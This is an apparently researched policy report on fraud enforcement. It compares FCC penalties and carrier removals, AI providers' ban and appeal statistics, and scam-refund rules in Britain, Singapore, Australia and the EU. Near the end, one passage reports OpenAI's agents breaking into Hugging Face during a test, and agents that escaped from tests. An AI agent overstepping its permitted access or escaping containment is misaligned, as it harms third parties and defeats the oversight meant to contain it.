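Hash matching is the AI companies' closest equivalent to a do-not-originate list. Companies calculate a short code, called a hash, from an uploaded image and compare it with the hashes of known child abuse images. In the first half of 2026, this method produced 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for such material, while a classifier for new images produced 2,018. Companies have no comparable list for fraud, because a scammer can have an AI model write a new letter for every victim.

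Companies rarely publish error rates, but Anthropic has published them for the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In early 2025, it reported that the classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. A newer version, described in January 2026, wrongly refused about 0.05%, which reduces mistaken refusals from 3,800 to 500 per million requests. Fraud classifiers probably do worse, because honest customers have many more reasons to write to people about their bank accounts than to ask about nerve agents.

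AI providers rely less on complaints than phone companies do, and their complaint channels may not work well. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's form for European users. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and covered self-harm and similar subjects, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles a bank's tip about fraud.

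### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many owners appeal and how often it reverses a ban. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, 2026). The figures for the second half of 2025 are Anthropic's, as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Successful appeals |
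|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. The company gives no reason for either change. It may have lowered its threshold for bans and made more mistakes, or it may have started granting appeals more readily. It may also have closed huge networks of fake accounts, which would explain the rise in bans but not the higher success rate of appeals.

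These percentages don't measure the rate of wrongful bans. The 42,000 reversals are 0.37% of all bans, but only 3.5% of banned customers appealed, and some honest people surely gave up and opened an account elsewhere. If all bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, since somebody running a thousand fake accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban. Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans and publishing the result.

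The totals also mix very different offenses. Anthropic bans people for fraud, hacking, breaking its terms of service, or using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, and it does not say how many bans were for each offense.

OpenAI's reports to the EU are even harder to interpret. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company may count several actions against a single piece of content and records warnings as suspensions, so the total number of suspensions would include customers who never lost access. The numbers for child abuse material are clearer. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026.

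### Protections that AI customers lack

A US carrier must notify a caller at once when its software blocks a call. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify customers and give reasons when it acts against them. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is a company's promise, made under pressure, and it covers only one kind of intervention.

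AI companies have no equivalent of the 24-hour update or the industry's two-day target either. OpenAI's customers can appeal by email, and the company says it "may reassess" the decision. The campaign No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users often have only "a form and silence", while a public post can sometimes force a company to look again. The campaign is not neutral, but companies could easily answer its complaint by publishing a deadline for reviewing appeals. An appeal may also require an ID check, which some honest customers cannot pass.

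The rule protecting 911 calls has no AI counterpart. If a hospital or crisis line builds its service on an AI model, one user's behavior could get the whole account banned. No US rule requires the provider to check first whether anyone depends on that account in an emergency.

European customers have somewhat more protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, they can challenge some decisions through the company's complaint system and then take the dispute to an independent body. But OpenAI's EU report covers ChatGPT and not the API, on which businesses depend. One independent body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes over suspended accounts on six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, but none of them is an AI chatbot (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

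Carriers feared liability for blocking calls, so the FCC could offer them protection on condition that they corrected their mistakes. AI regulators lack that bargaining position because AI companies can already turn customers away under their own contracts. A regulator that wanted those customers to have a similar right to correction would have to impose it or find something else to offer the companies.

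## Did fines and exclusion from the network change what carriers do?

Fines have had some effect on established carriers, which have money and a reputation to lose. They have much less effect on the small companies behind many scam calls, because the government seldom collects the money. Cutting a carrier off from the network is faster and doesn't depend on collecting anything. But the FCC has mostly done this to companies that neglected their paperwork, and the people behind an excluded carrier can start another one.

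### From a proposed fine to a payment

To fine a company, the FCC first issues a notice of apparent liability that sets out the violations and proposes an amount. The company can respond before the FCC decides whether to confirm the fine in a forfeiture order. If the company doesn't pay, the FCC refers the matter to the Justice Department, which has five years from the date of the order to sue for the money.

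Steve Kramer's $6 million fine for the fake Biden calls went through the FCC's part of this process quickly, in a little over six months from proposal to referral. But the FCC told Congress that neither it nor the attorney general had collected any fines in 2024 for violations of the main law on robocalls and spoofing. (Lingo Telecom's $1 million settlement doesn't count, because that case was about the rules for signing calls.)

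The FCC also listed ten unpaid fines, totaling roughly $900 million, that it had referred since August 2018. Six of the ten orders are now more than five years old, so the Justice Department can no longer collect those fines unless it sued in time. It did sue Scott Rhodes, who had made thousands of spoofed robocalls, and a judge in Montana ordered him to pay $9.9 million about three years after the FCC's order. The FCC has sometimes used up part of the five years before referring a case. It fined John Spiller and his associates $225 million in 2021 but didn't refer the case until June 2023.

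### The Supreme Court's decision in FCC v. AT&T

Until June 2026 it was unclear whether the FCC could impose fines. In *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court had barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from fining people for fraud without a jury trial, and phone companies argued that the FCC's fines had the same defect.

The test case was about the privacy of customers' location data, not robocalls. The FCC had fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million over how they handled that data. All four paid and appealed. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine, and two others upheld the rest.

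On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court reasoned that an FCC order doesn't oblige anyone to pay. A company can ignore it and wait for the Justice Department to sue. No interest builds up, there is no penalty for refusing, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in its other proceedings. If the case reaches trial, the government has to prove everything again before a jury, and the FCC's findings carry no weight.

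So the FCC kept its power to fine because that power is weaker than many carriers had assumed. The Congressional Research Service thinks companies may now refuse more often to pay. Few had done so before, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026). The law firm believes the FCC still has considerable leverage, because many companies would rather settle than go through a long, expensive investigation and then wait years for a Justice Department suit that may never come.

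That seems right for a company like AT&T, which needs the FCC's cooperation on many other matters. It is much less convincing for a carrier that has a virtual office and doesn't plan to be in business next year, since such a carrier would be happy to wait.

### Why $2,500 a call deters so little

The FCC has proposed fining carriers $2,500 per call for breaking know-your-customer rules, because a fine per customer would be the same no matter how many illegal calls the customer made.

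A six-second call earns the originating provider about a tenth of a cent, so the fine for one call would equal the revenue from about 2.5 million calls. A provider that originated a million illegal calls would take in about $1,000 and, in theory, owe $2.5 billion.

In practice, the FCC fines only the calls that its staff have checked individually. In the Voxbeam case, staff confirmed that each call they counted had shown a US number and gone to a US subscriber, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Counting all of Voxbeam's calls would have raised the starting figure for the fine from $5.6 million to $152 million. The size of a fine therefore depends heavily on how many calls staff have time to verify, which weakens the FCC's argument for counting calls.

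There is a larger problem with collection. The earlier sum used *pF*, the chance of getting caught times the fine, but for a small carrier that figure is too high. The government must also win in court and find the money, which happens with some chance *q*, and it can't take more than the company has left, *W*. The expected payment is then

*p* × *q* × (the smaller of *F* and *W*)

Suppose a small carrier has $100,000 in the bank. In David Frankel's example, one robocaller earned the originating provider about $4,000 a month.

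| | Chance of a fine | Chance of collecting | Fine | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 5% | $5 million | $500 |
| Ten times the fine | 10% | 5% | $50 million | $500 |
| Reliable collection | 10% | 80% | $5 million | $8,000 |

In this example, a larger fine has no effect because the company couldn't have paid the smaller one, but collecting fines reliably turns a profitable month into a loss. The chances used here are invented, and 10% is high, given that the FCC's account of 2024 mentions only one proposed fine against a carrier, Lingo, although tracebacks identified 714 carriers that year.

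An established company has more to lose than the fine. Lingo and Voxbeam both changed their procedures, and Telnyx lost customers before anyone had ruled on its case. A large fine clearly matters to companies like these, but these companies already had better reasons to screen customers than a carrier that makes its money from robocalls.

### How the FCC cuts off a carrier

The FCC doesn't need the Justice Department to cut a carrier off. It takes these steps:

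1. **Notice of suspected illegal traffic.** The FCC identifies particular calls. The carrier must investigate, block those calls and similar ones, and report back. If it hasn't dealt with them within 48 hours, the carriers next to it may stop taking its traffic.
2. **Initial determination order.** If the carrier doesn't answer, answers badly or keeps sending similar calls, the FCC finds that it has broken the rules and gives it a last chance to respond.
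3. **Final determination order.** Carriers immediately downstream must refuse all its calls, starting 30 days later.
4. **Removal from the register.** Other carriers must stop taking calls directly from it within two business days. The company can't file a new entry without permission from two FCC offices.

The FCC can also go straight to removing a carrier that has a defective entry or ignores traceback requests, though it has to give the carrier a chance to respond.

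In 2024 the agency seldom went further than sending a notice. Its report to Congress describes notices to five carriers but only one initial order, against Veriwave Telco, which hadn't answered a notice about "tax relief" robocalls.

### SK Teleco and its neighbors

The case against SK Teleco shows how long the process takes. In early 2025 people got recorded calls in which "Mary" or "Kimberly," supposedly from Walmart, said someone had ordered a PlayStation 5 for $919.45 on their account. Some who pressed 1 to cancel reached a person who pretended to work for a federal agency and asked for their Social Security number.

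The FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) describes how SK Teleco ignored 16 traceback requests dated 31 March to 11 April 2025. The company later said that it had cut off the customers responsible on 12 April. When the FCC sent its notice in December, SK Teleco replied that the requests had landed in a spam folder, promised stricter checks, and claimed that it had answered all 16 or was about to. The Industry Traceback Group confirmed that it hadn't. The initial order was delivered by certified mail and signed for in April 2026, but SK Teleco didn't reply. The FCC issued the final order in June, about 16 months after the calls.

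The FCC removed SK Teleco from the register the same day. The carriers connected to it therefore had only two business days to stop taking its calls, so the 30-day period in the blocking order hardly mattered.

The carriers serving SK Teleco could have cut it off much earlier, since repeated tracebacks had shown them where the scam calls came from. The FCC cites their failure to act as a sign that some carriers won't cut off a bad company even when the evidence is clear. But the June order imposes no penalty on them, and they kept whatever SK Teleco had paid them.

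The case also shows why a carrier's claim to have cut off a customer is weak evidence. The FCC acted because SK Teleco hadn't answered the tracebacks or the initial order. It didn't determine whether the Walmart callers had lost their service, or whether they had opened another account.

Another carrier, Belthrough, got its notice in September 2025, an initial order in February 2026 and a final order the next month. The FCC found that it had kept transmitting suspected illegal calls, including some that impersonated banks, according to a law firm's summary, TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). Both cases took about six months from notice to removal. A carrier that doesn't intend to comply can apparently keep operating for about half a year after its first warning, unless the carriers connected to it act on their own.

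### Removing carriers in bulk

The FCC has removed far more carriers for defective register entries than for scam calls. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their entries or explain why they should stay in the register. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 of them, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback as the originating provider, the gateway provider or a company that didn't respond. It removed more than 1,200 others on 25 August, according to the FCC (2025).

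Those entries lacked information that carriers had been required to add by February 2024. The FCC told the companies about the problem in March 2024, but almost 17 months later they still hadn't fixed it, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025). Some of the companies may have been out of business, in which case removing them wouldn't have stopped any calls.

The FCC (2026) then removed a smaller batch of 14 companies on 2 September 2026, including Conference America, Dixie Net Communications and Skycom Healthcare. It accused them of ignoring an order to correct their entries, not of carrying illegal calls.

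TransNexus calculated that the two batches of removals in August 2025 made up about 13.7% of the register, which implies roughly 10,100 entries before the removals and 8,700 afterwards. In April 2026 the FCC counted 10,872. If both counts cover the same kind of entry, the register gained more than 2,000 carriers in eight months, more than the FCC had removed. Many of these are surely honest newcomers, and others may have refiled with permission. But the removals evidently didn't make it hard to get onto the register.

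In November 2026, 49 attorneys general asked the FCC to check every entry in its Robocall Mitigation Database before a company can start sending calls (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2026). They also want the FCC to publish all past entries (Eastwood, *Improvements to Federal Robocall Database Led By Attorney General*, 2026). Publishing past entries would probably do more against companies that return under new names, because carriers could compare an applicant's address and managers with those of companies the FCC has removed.

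### Going after the owners

State prosecutors have also acted on their own. In August 2025, a group of 51 attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 carriers. The letters added little for seven of those carriers, which had already been removed from the register.

Lawsuits are a more serious threat. In May 2023, 49 attorneys general sued Avid Telecom, an Arizona internet-phone company, along with its owner, Michael Lansky, and a vice president, Stacey Reeves. They alleged that Avid carried more than 24 billion calls in about four years, and that over 90% of them lasted less than 15 seconds. They also said the traceback group had notified Avid of suspect calls at least 329 times. Avid's lawyer denied that the company had broken the law.

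At a tenth of a cent each, 24 billion calls would have brought in about $24 million. A carrier with that much revenue at stake has little reason to respond to a traceback notice unless it faces a penalty for ignoring it.

A suit like this avoids several of the FCC's difficulties. The states don't have to wait for the Justice Department, and a court can order payment directly. They also sued the people who ran the company, so the owner can't escape a judgment just by closing it. The federal Telemarketing Sales Rule, one of the rules they relied on, forbids substantially helping an illegal telemarketer while knowing what he is doing or deliberately avoiding finding out. That covers a carrier that never made a scam call itself. But the states have to prove what the carrier knew, which takes far longer than showing that it missed a 24-hour deadline.

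The FCC has also tried to follow people instead of companies. In May 2024 it publicly classified a group it calls Royal Tiger as a threat to consumers. The group has members in the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and India. The classification is a warning to other carriers rather than a punishment, and it only works if they check who they are dealing with.

### Did carriers change because of the sanctions?

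The best evidence that these penalties changed what carriers do comes from the FCC's December 2024 order. About 1,000 of the 2,411 companies it named were not among those removed in August 2025, presumably because most of them had corrected their entries or given the FCC a good explanation. The FCC had told each company the consequence of doing nothing, so it is reasonable to credit the threat. But the improvement was in paperwork, and a company can describe a good plan against robocalls without following it.

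Fewer carriers repeatedly ignored traceback requests in 2024 than in 2023, but the mass removals came later, so they can't explain the drop. A more likely cause is the 24-hour deadline for answering requests, which took effect in January 2024.

Robocalls had fallen for three straight months before the August 2025 removals and were about level with a year earlier, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Removes More Than 1,200 Providers From Robocall Mitigation Database*. Anyone comparing spring with autumn that year would therefore credit the removals with a decline that began before them.

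Carriers almost certainly spend more on compliance than before. They now pay for signing credentials and an annual filing fee, and many buy software to screen calls. But this spending measures effort, and carriers could spend more without stopping more scam calls. They also have to pay some of it to stay on the register, which a fraudulent carrier will do as readily as an honest one.

A better test would be for the traceback group to look for the same recordings on other networks after the FCC removes a carrier. If they came back within days, the removal would only have moved the customer to another carrier, but it would have done some good if they stayed away for months. The group already collects recordings and traces the calls, so it has much of what it would need.

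### What penalties can reach an AI provider?

AI companies face public penalties too, but in December 2026 few of these apply to a provider that knowingly lets customers commit fraud.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws mainly address catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could probably comply with both laws without acting against thousands of scammers who use its models.

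The EU's AI Act comes closer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's access to the market, according to The Next Web. Companies with the most powerful models must also reduce "systemic" risks. If one of them kept serving customers who used its model for large-scale hacking, the Commission could plausibly argue that the company had neglected this duty. The argument would be much weaker for ordinary scam letters. But the Commission could collect fines more easily than the FCC does, since a company with billions in revenue can't close its office and reopen under another name.

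The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the government's approach as a licensing system in practice, but did not connect the withdrawal to how well Anthropic polices its customers. The government can also exclude phone companies on national security grounds without a finding about particular scam calls. According to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026), the FCC barred several Chinese carriers from direct access to US phone numbers in November to prevent spying as well as robocalls.

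The closest American precedent for punishing an AI company that tolerates misuse is a small case that the government has since abandoned. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The FTC said subscribers could use these reviews to deceive shoppers, and it ordered Rytr to stop offering the feature. In December 2025 it set the order aside, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. The Telemarketing Sales Rule isn't limited to carriers, so in principle it could still reach a company that knowingly supplied an AI voice service to phone scammers.

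California's suit against OpenAI concerns the company's own agents rather than misuse by customers. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to the Los Angeles Times, California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The telephone equivalent would be a carrier whose own equipment started making illegal calls. If California wins, AI companies will have a stronger reason to contain their agents, but the ruling might not cover customers who use AI to write scam letters. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, also over agents that escaped from tests.

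### Who could exclude an AI company?

Excluding a phone carrier works because it needs other carriers to deliver its calls. An AI model provider doesn't need other model providers to reach its customers, who connect to it over the internet. Exclusion would have to come from its suppliers and distributors, such as the cloud company that rents it chips or the app store that offers its chatbot.

These companies would have conflicts of interest in judging misuse. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three also develop their own models. They might overlook misuse at a company they have invested in or exaggerate it at a competitor. The FCC has the same worry about large carriers cutting off small ones, but a small carrier can usually find another company to connect to.

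A regulator would also have trouble convincing the largest providers that it would shut them down. The FCC removes carriers that few people would miss, and it is hard to imagine the agency removing Verizon, whose customers need to be able to call 911. Shutting down a model provider with hundreds of millions of users would likewise do far more harm than most of the misuse it was meant to punish, and the provider would know that. A threat to suspend one model, or to stop the provider from signing up new API customers until it improves its checks, would be more believable. The June withdrawal affected particular models while Anthropic stayed in business.

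Exclusion is much more practical against the smaller companies in the chain. A model provider can close the account of a reseller that won't say who its customers are, and a cloud company can drop a small firm that hosts open-weight models for criminals. For this to work as it does with phone carriers, other providers would also have to refuse the same company. The few leading model providers could easily arrange this, perhaps too easily, since a developer wrongly shut out by all of them would have nowhere else to buy the best models. A scammer who only needs fluent letters could still switch to an open-weight model the same day.

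## What happens when companies must compensate fraud victims?

Banks seem to prevent more fraud when they have to refund victims, judging by Britain, where a refund rule took effect in October 2024. There is much less evidence about phone companies. Singapore's mobile carriers may have to pay victims of one kind of scam, and Australia's will face a broader duty from March 2027. British and American carriers have no comparable duty.

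### Fines and refunds

When a company must refund fraud victims, its expected cost depends much less on how many cases a regulator has time to check. A company pays a fine to the state only if a regulator finds and proves a violation, whereas victims who are owed refunds already know about their losses and have a good reason to report them.

However, only half of British victims ask for their money back, according to a survey cited in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). If half of victims claim and two banks share each refund, a £10,000 scam costs each bank £2,500 on average. By comparison, the small phone carrier in the earlier example could expect to pay $500 when facing a $5 million fine.

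A company can refund victims only if it has the money. Banks need a license and enough capital to stay in business, but a victim who wins a claim against a small carrier could recover as little from it as the US government usually does.

Lawmakers must also decide whether a careful company has to pay. It does under strict liability, but under liability for breach it pays only if it failed to do something the rules required.

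Suppose a bank can buy software for £1 million a year that would prevent £3 million in customer losses. If the bank must refund every loss, it will buy the software without being told to. If it pays only when it has breached its duties, it has little financial reason to buy the software unless the rules require it, so the regulator has to know what works and keep its list of duties up to date. Sharing the refunds also weakens the incentive. A bank that pays half of each loss would save £1.5 million, so it would buy the software at £1 million but not at £2 million, even though the software would still prevent £3 million in losses.

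Making companies compensate victims only when they have breached their duties is fairer to a company that checked its customer properly and was fooled. It also gives people more reason to guard against fraud, since they may not get their money back.

### Britain's near-automatic refunds

The British rule covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending them money. Ordinary law offered victims little help because they had ordered the payments themselves. In 2018 a fraudster persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that her bank, Barclays, had no general duty to protect her from her own clear instructions.

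Many large banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code. Frontier Economics reports that the code's members returned 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, while other firms returned 17%.

Since October 2024, the victim's bank has normally had to refund her within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. It then recovers half from the bank that received the money. The victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who ignored warnings or otherwise failed to take enough care. Neither exception applies to a customer who was vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect herself.

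The rule covers payments between UK accounts, but not payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or disputes over bad workmanship. More than 99% of eligible claims fall below the cap, so these exclusions probably matter more than the cap. Philipp would get nothing under this rule, because her money went abroad.

Britain was the only country to require refunds for this kind of fraud, according to a June 2026 Reuters report by Seers.

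### Singapore puts phone companies second

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, a set of guidelines, took effect on 16 December 2024, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) explains. It covers phishing, in which a victim enters her bank details on a fake website and the criminal uses them to take her money. It doesn't cover a victim who makes the transfer herself or reads out her password over the phone.

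In Singapore, the authorities first check whether the bank met its duties, such as notifying customers of outgoing payments as they happen. They added a duty to watch for fraud after a public consultation, according to Goh and Tok (2024), in *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*. If the bank failed in any of its duties, it should bear the whole loss.

Under Singapore's framework, if the bank met its duties, the authorities check whether the mobile carrier met its own. The carrier must deliver texts that show a sender's name only if they come from authorized senders' agents, and it must filter all texts for malicious links. A carrier that failed in these duties should cover the full loss. If neither company failed, the victim gets nothing under the framework, according to an official explainer from IMDA, Singapore's communications regulator.

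This order means the authorities don't have to decide how to divide the blame, but a carrier with a broken filter pays nothing if the bank also failed to send an alert. The carrier's duties are also fairly easy to meet. If it runs its filter but misses a new scam link, it owes nothing, so the framework gives it little reason to build a better filter than the rules require.

### Australia's shared liability

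Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, phone companies and large digital platforms. Parliament passed the law in February 2025, and the government named the three industries in May 2026. Their main duties start on 31 March 2027, so there are no results yet.

Companies must take "reasonable steps" to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), a law firm's guide, says detailed codes would be the main test of what is reasonable. But the codes set only a minimum, and a large company may have to do more. The draft code for banks includes checking that the name on an account matches the name the customer typed, warning customers about risky payments, and blocking accounts linked to scams.

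The draft telecoms code singles out services that can hide scam traffic, such as bulk texting and the use of Australian numbers from overseas. The Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) asks what extra checks carriers should make before selling these services, and whether the duties could stop carriers from delivering legitimate calls and messages.

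Under the Australian Treasury's position paper *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), a company that breaches its duties would be liable to the victim. If several companies did, they would share the loss equally. In exceptional cases they could split it differently, but only if they all agreed, and a company that would pay more under the new split has no reason to agree.

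The government also wants companies to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically, because investigating such a claim can cost more than the claim is worth. For these small losses, the scheme would work much like Britain's.

A victim who is unhappy with the companies' answer can go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. Its proposed rules would allow compensation of up to A$1.263 million per scam for direct losses, according to Mallesons' *AFCA consults on proposed Scam Rules ahead of SPF launch* (2026). Mallesons notes that the draft government rules didn't yet set out how the authority should divide liability. The final complaint rules are due in early 2027, shortly before companies must follow them.

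Australia will let victims sue companies while keeping fines of up to A$50 million per violation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

### The European Union adds platforms

In November 2025 the European Parliament and the EU's member governments reached a deal on new payment rules. As of December 2026, banks do not yet have to follow them. Under the rules, if a criminal pretends to be from the victim's bank and tricks her into paying, the bank would have to refund her in full if she reports the fraud to the bank and the police. She can lose this right if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. A bank would also have to cover losses if it lacked proper fraud controls.

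A bank that has refunded a victim can recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. The platform therefore becomes liable only after a warning, which partly solves the problem of deciding what it should have known. But the first victims of a new advertisement may lose their money before anyone reports it.

The European Commission's original 2023 proposal placed a lighter duty on phone companies. They would have to cooperate with banks against spoofing, but national law would decide whether a bank could claim money from them.

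Ireland clearly needs broader refunds. APP fraud now accounts for more than 45% of payment fraud by value there, up from 35% in 2024, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*, an article on a review by the Irish central bank. The European Commission has separately accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). A fine in that case wouldn't by itself repay people who lost money to the scams.

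### One loss under four systems

Suppose the man pretending to be from the pensioner's bank persuades her to transfer 10,000 pounds, dollars or euros to an account in the same country. She has taken reasonable care and reports the fraud at once.

| System | What she gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £10,000, or £9,900 if her bank applies the full excess | Without the excess, £5,000 from each bank |
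| Singapore | Nothing under the framework, because she made the transfer herself | Nobody |
| Australia, from 31 March 2027 | A$10,000 if at least one regulated company breached its duties, otherwise nothing | Her bank alone if only it failed; A$5,000 each if her bank and a phone company failed |
| European Union, once the new rules apply | €10,000, because he impersonated her own bank | Her bank, which could look to national law for a claim against a phone company |

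Small changes to the story would change who owes her money and what she has to prove. In Singapore, if the man had texted her a link to a fake bank website and used her details to take the money, her bank would owe her S$10,000 for breaching a duty. If only her mobile carrier had breached a duty, the carrier would owe her that amount instead. In the EU, if he had pretended to be from the tax office, the rule on bank impersonation wouldn't apply, and she would need to show that her bank's fraud controls were inadequate.

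In Australia she would get the full A$10,000 even if the man had used a company outside the three regulated industries, such as an AI provider. The Treasury wants companies to ignore the role of unregulated firms when they divide a loss, because otherwise the victim would have to bear those firms' share.

### What changed in Britain

Frontier Economics compared the first year of the British rule with the period before it.

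| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lost money refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Scam payments per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Amount lost per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |

Adjusted for the time of year, monthly losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a drop equivalent to £73 million a year. Banks' total spending on refunds didn't change, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses.

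The compensation rule took effect for every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics instead looked at which banks improved. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%. We would expect this pattern if liability caused the improvement, since the banks with the highest rates stood to pay the most compensation relative to their size. But unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, and some of these banks were adding controls that others already had.

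One firm outside the old voluntary code said in an interview that its chief executive reviewed its fraud defenses because of the new liability. The firm then bought new detection models, began holding risky payments for review and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. The firm had an interest in presenting itself well, but it also had a financial reason to make the changes it described.

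UK Finance, the banks' trade body, disputes that fraud is falling. Losses to APP fraud rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, according to UK Finance figures reported by Seers. Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Most of the disagreement comes from how scams are dated. UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, so a claim from early 2026 could easily involve a payment made in the second half of 2024, around the time the rule began. This difference in dating is still a plausible explanation, but it will become less so with each new set of figures. Frontier Economics also couldn't yet measure what happened to scams that are slow to come to light,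 which tend to be large.

Banks spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on fraud prevention, paperwork and disputes. Subtracting that from the £73 million benefit leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Refunds don't count as a benefit because they move the loss from victims to banks. If the rule also pushed some fraud into payments abroad, the net benefit could be close to zero.

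Victims are clearly better off. PSR (2026) reports that banks returned 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. About 137,000 of the 438,300 claims didn't qualify. Including ineligible losses, the figure is 65%, which is closer to what a victim can expect. Refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms recorded claims differently.

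### Do customers become careless?

So far there is little sign that people take less care with payments when they expect a refund. Banks rejected about 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and Frontier Economics found that they rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the fraud.

But these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Banks said the exception for careless customers is hard to use, and one firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others rejected none. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the refund rule. People can't become careless because of a rule they don't know about, so its effect on how careful they are can be tested properly only if it becomes well known.

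Gilbert + Tobin mentions the objection that Australia's automatic refunds could become a "honeypot" for false claims. A gang that got away with 100 invented losses of A$2,900 each would collect A$290,000. Losses must be verified, but automatic refunds are meant to avoid a full investigation. Australia's Treasury has asked whether companies should be able to deduct an excess from refunds, as in Britain. That would discourage honest small claims more than organized fraud.

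### Blocked payments and closed accounts

A company that must compensate customers for fraud but not for inconvenience will tend to block too much. A separate change to British law in October 2024 lets banks delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days. Frontier Economics found more delays and warnings, mainly for risky payments such as those to cryptocurrency firms or foreign accounts. Use of the main instant-payment system kept growing, so the delays evidently didn't deter many people.

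Account closures are harder to judge. The receiving bank now pays half of each refund, so it has a strong reason to close any account that might belong to a "mule" (someone who passes on stolen money). Some firms told Frontier Economics that banks may stop serving riskier customers, but the evaluation doesn't report how many honest people lost an account, and its range of £17 million to £29 million doesn't include the harm to them.

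The Digital Economy Council of Australia's *DECA SPF Submission* (2026) argues that the proposed banking code would entrench "debanking", the refusal of banks to serve a whole industry. The council represents digital-asset businesses, which have the most to lose. The draft code requires banks to undo a block as soon as practicable if the activity wasn't a scam. That helps a customer whose payment was delayed, but it won't help much if a bank declines to open the account.

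### Paying for somebody else's failure

British banks object that they pay for fraud that starts elsewhere. UK Finance says that "only the banking sector reimburses victims, but this is not stopping fraud." Regulatory figures cited by Frontier Economics support the claim that the fraud starts elsewhere. Scams that begin with a call or text make up 12% of cases but 31% of the money lost, while those that begin on online platforms make up 69% of cases and 30% of the money lost. The average scam that begins with a call or text therefore costs about six times as much as one that begins online.

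A bank can stop a payment even if it couldn't stop the phone call. The receiving bank also chose to open the money mule's account. The large cuts in fraud at the worst banks suggest that they could have done more all along.

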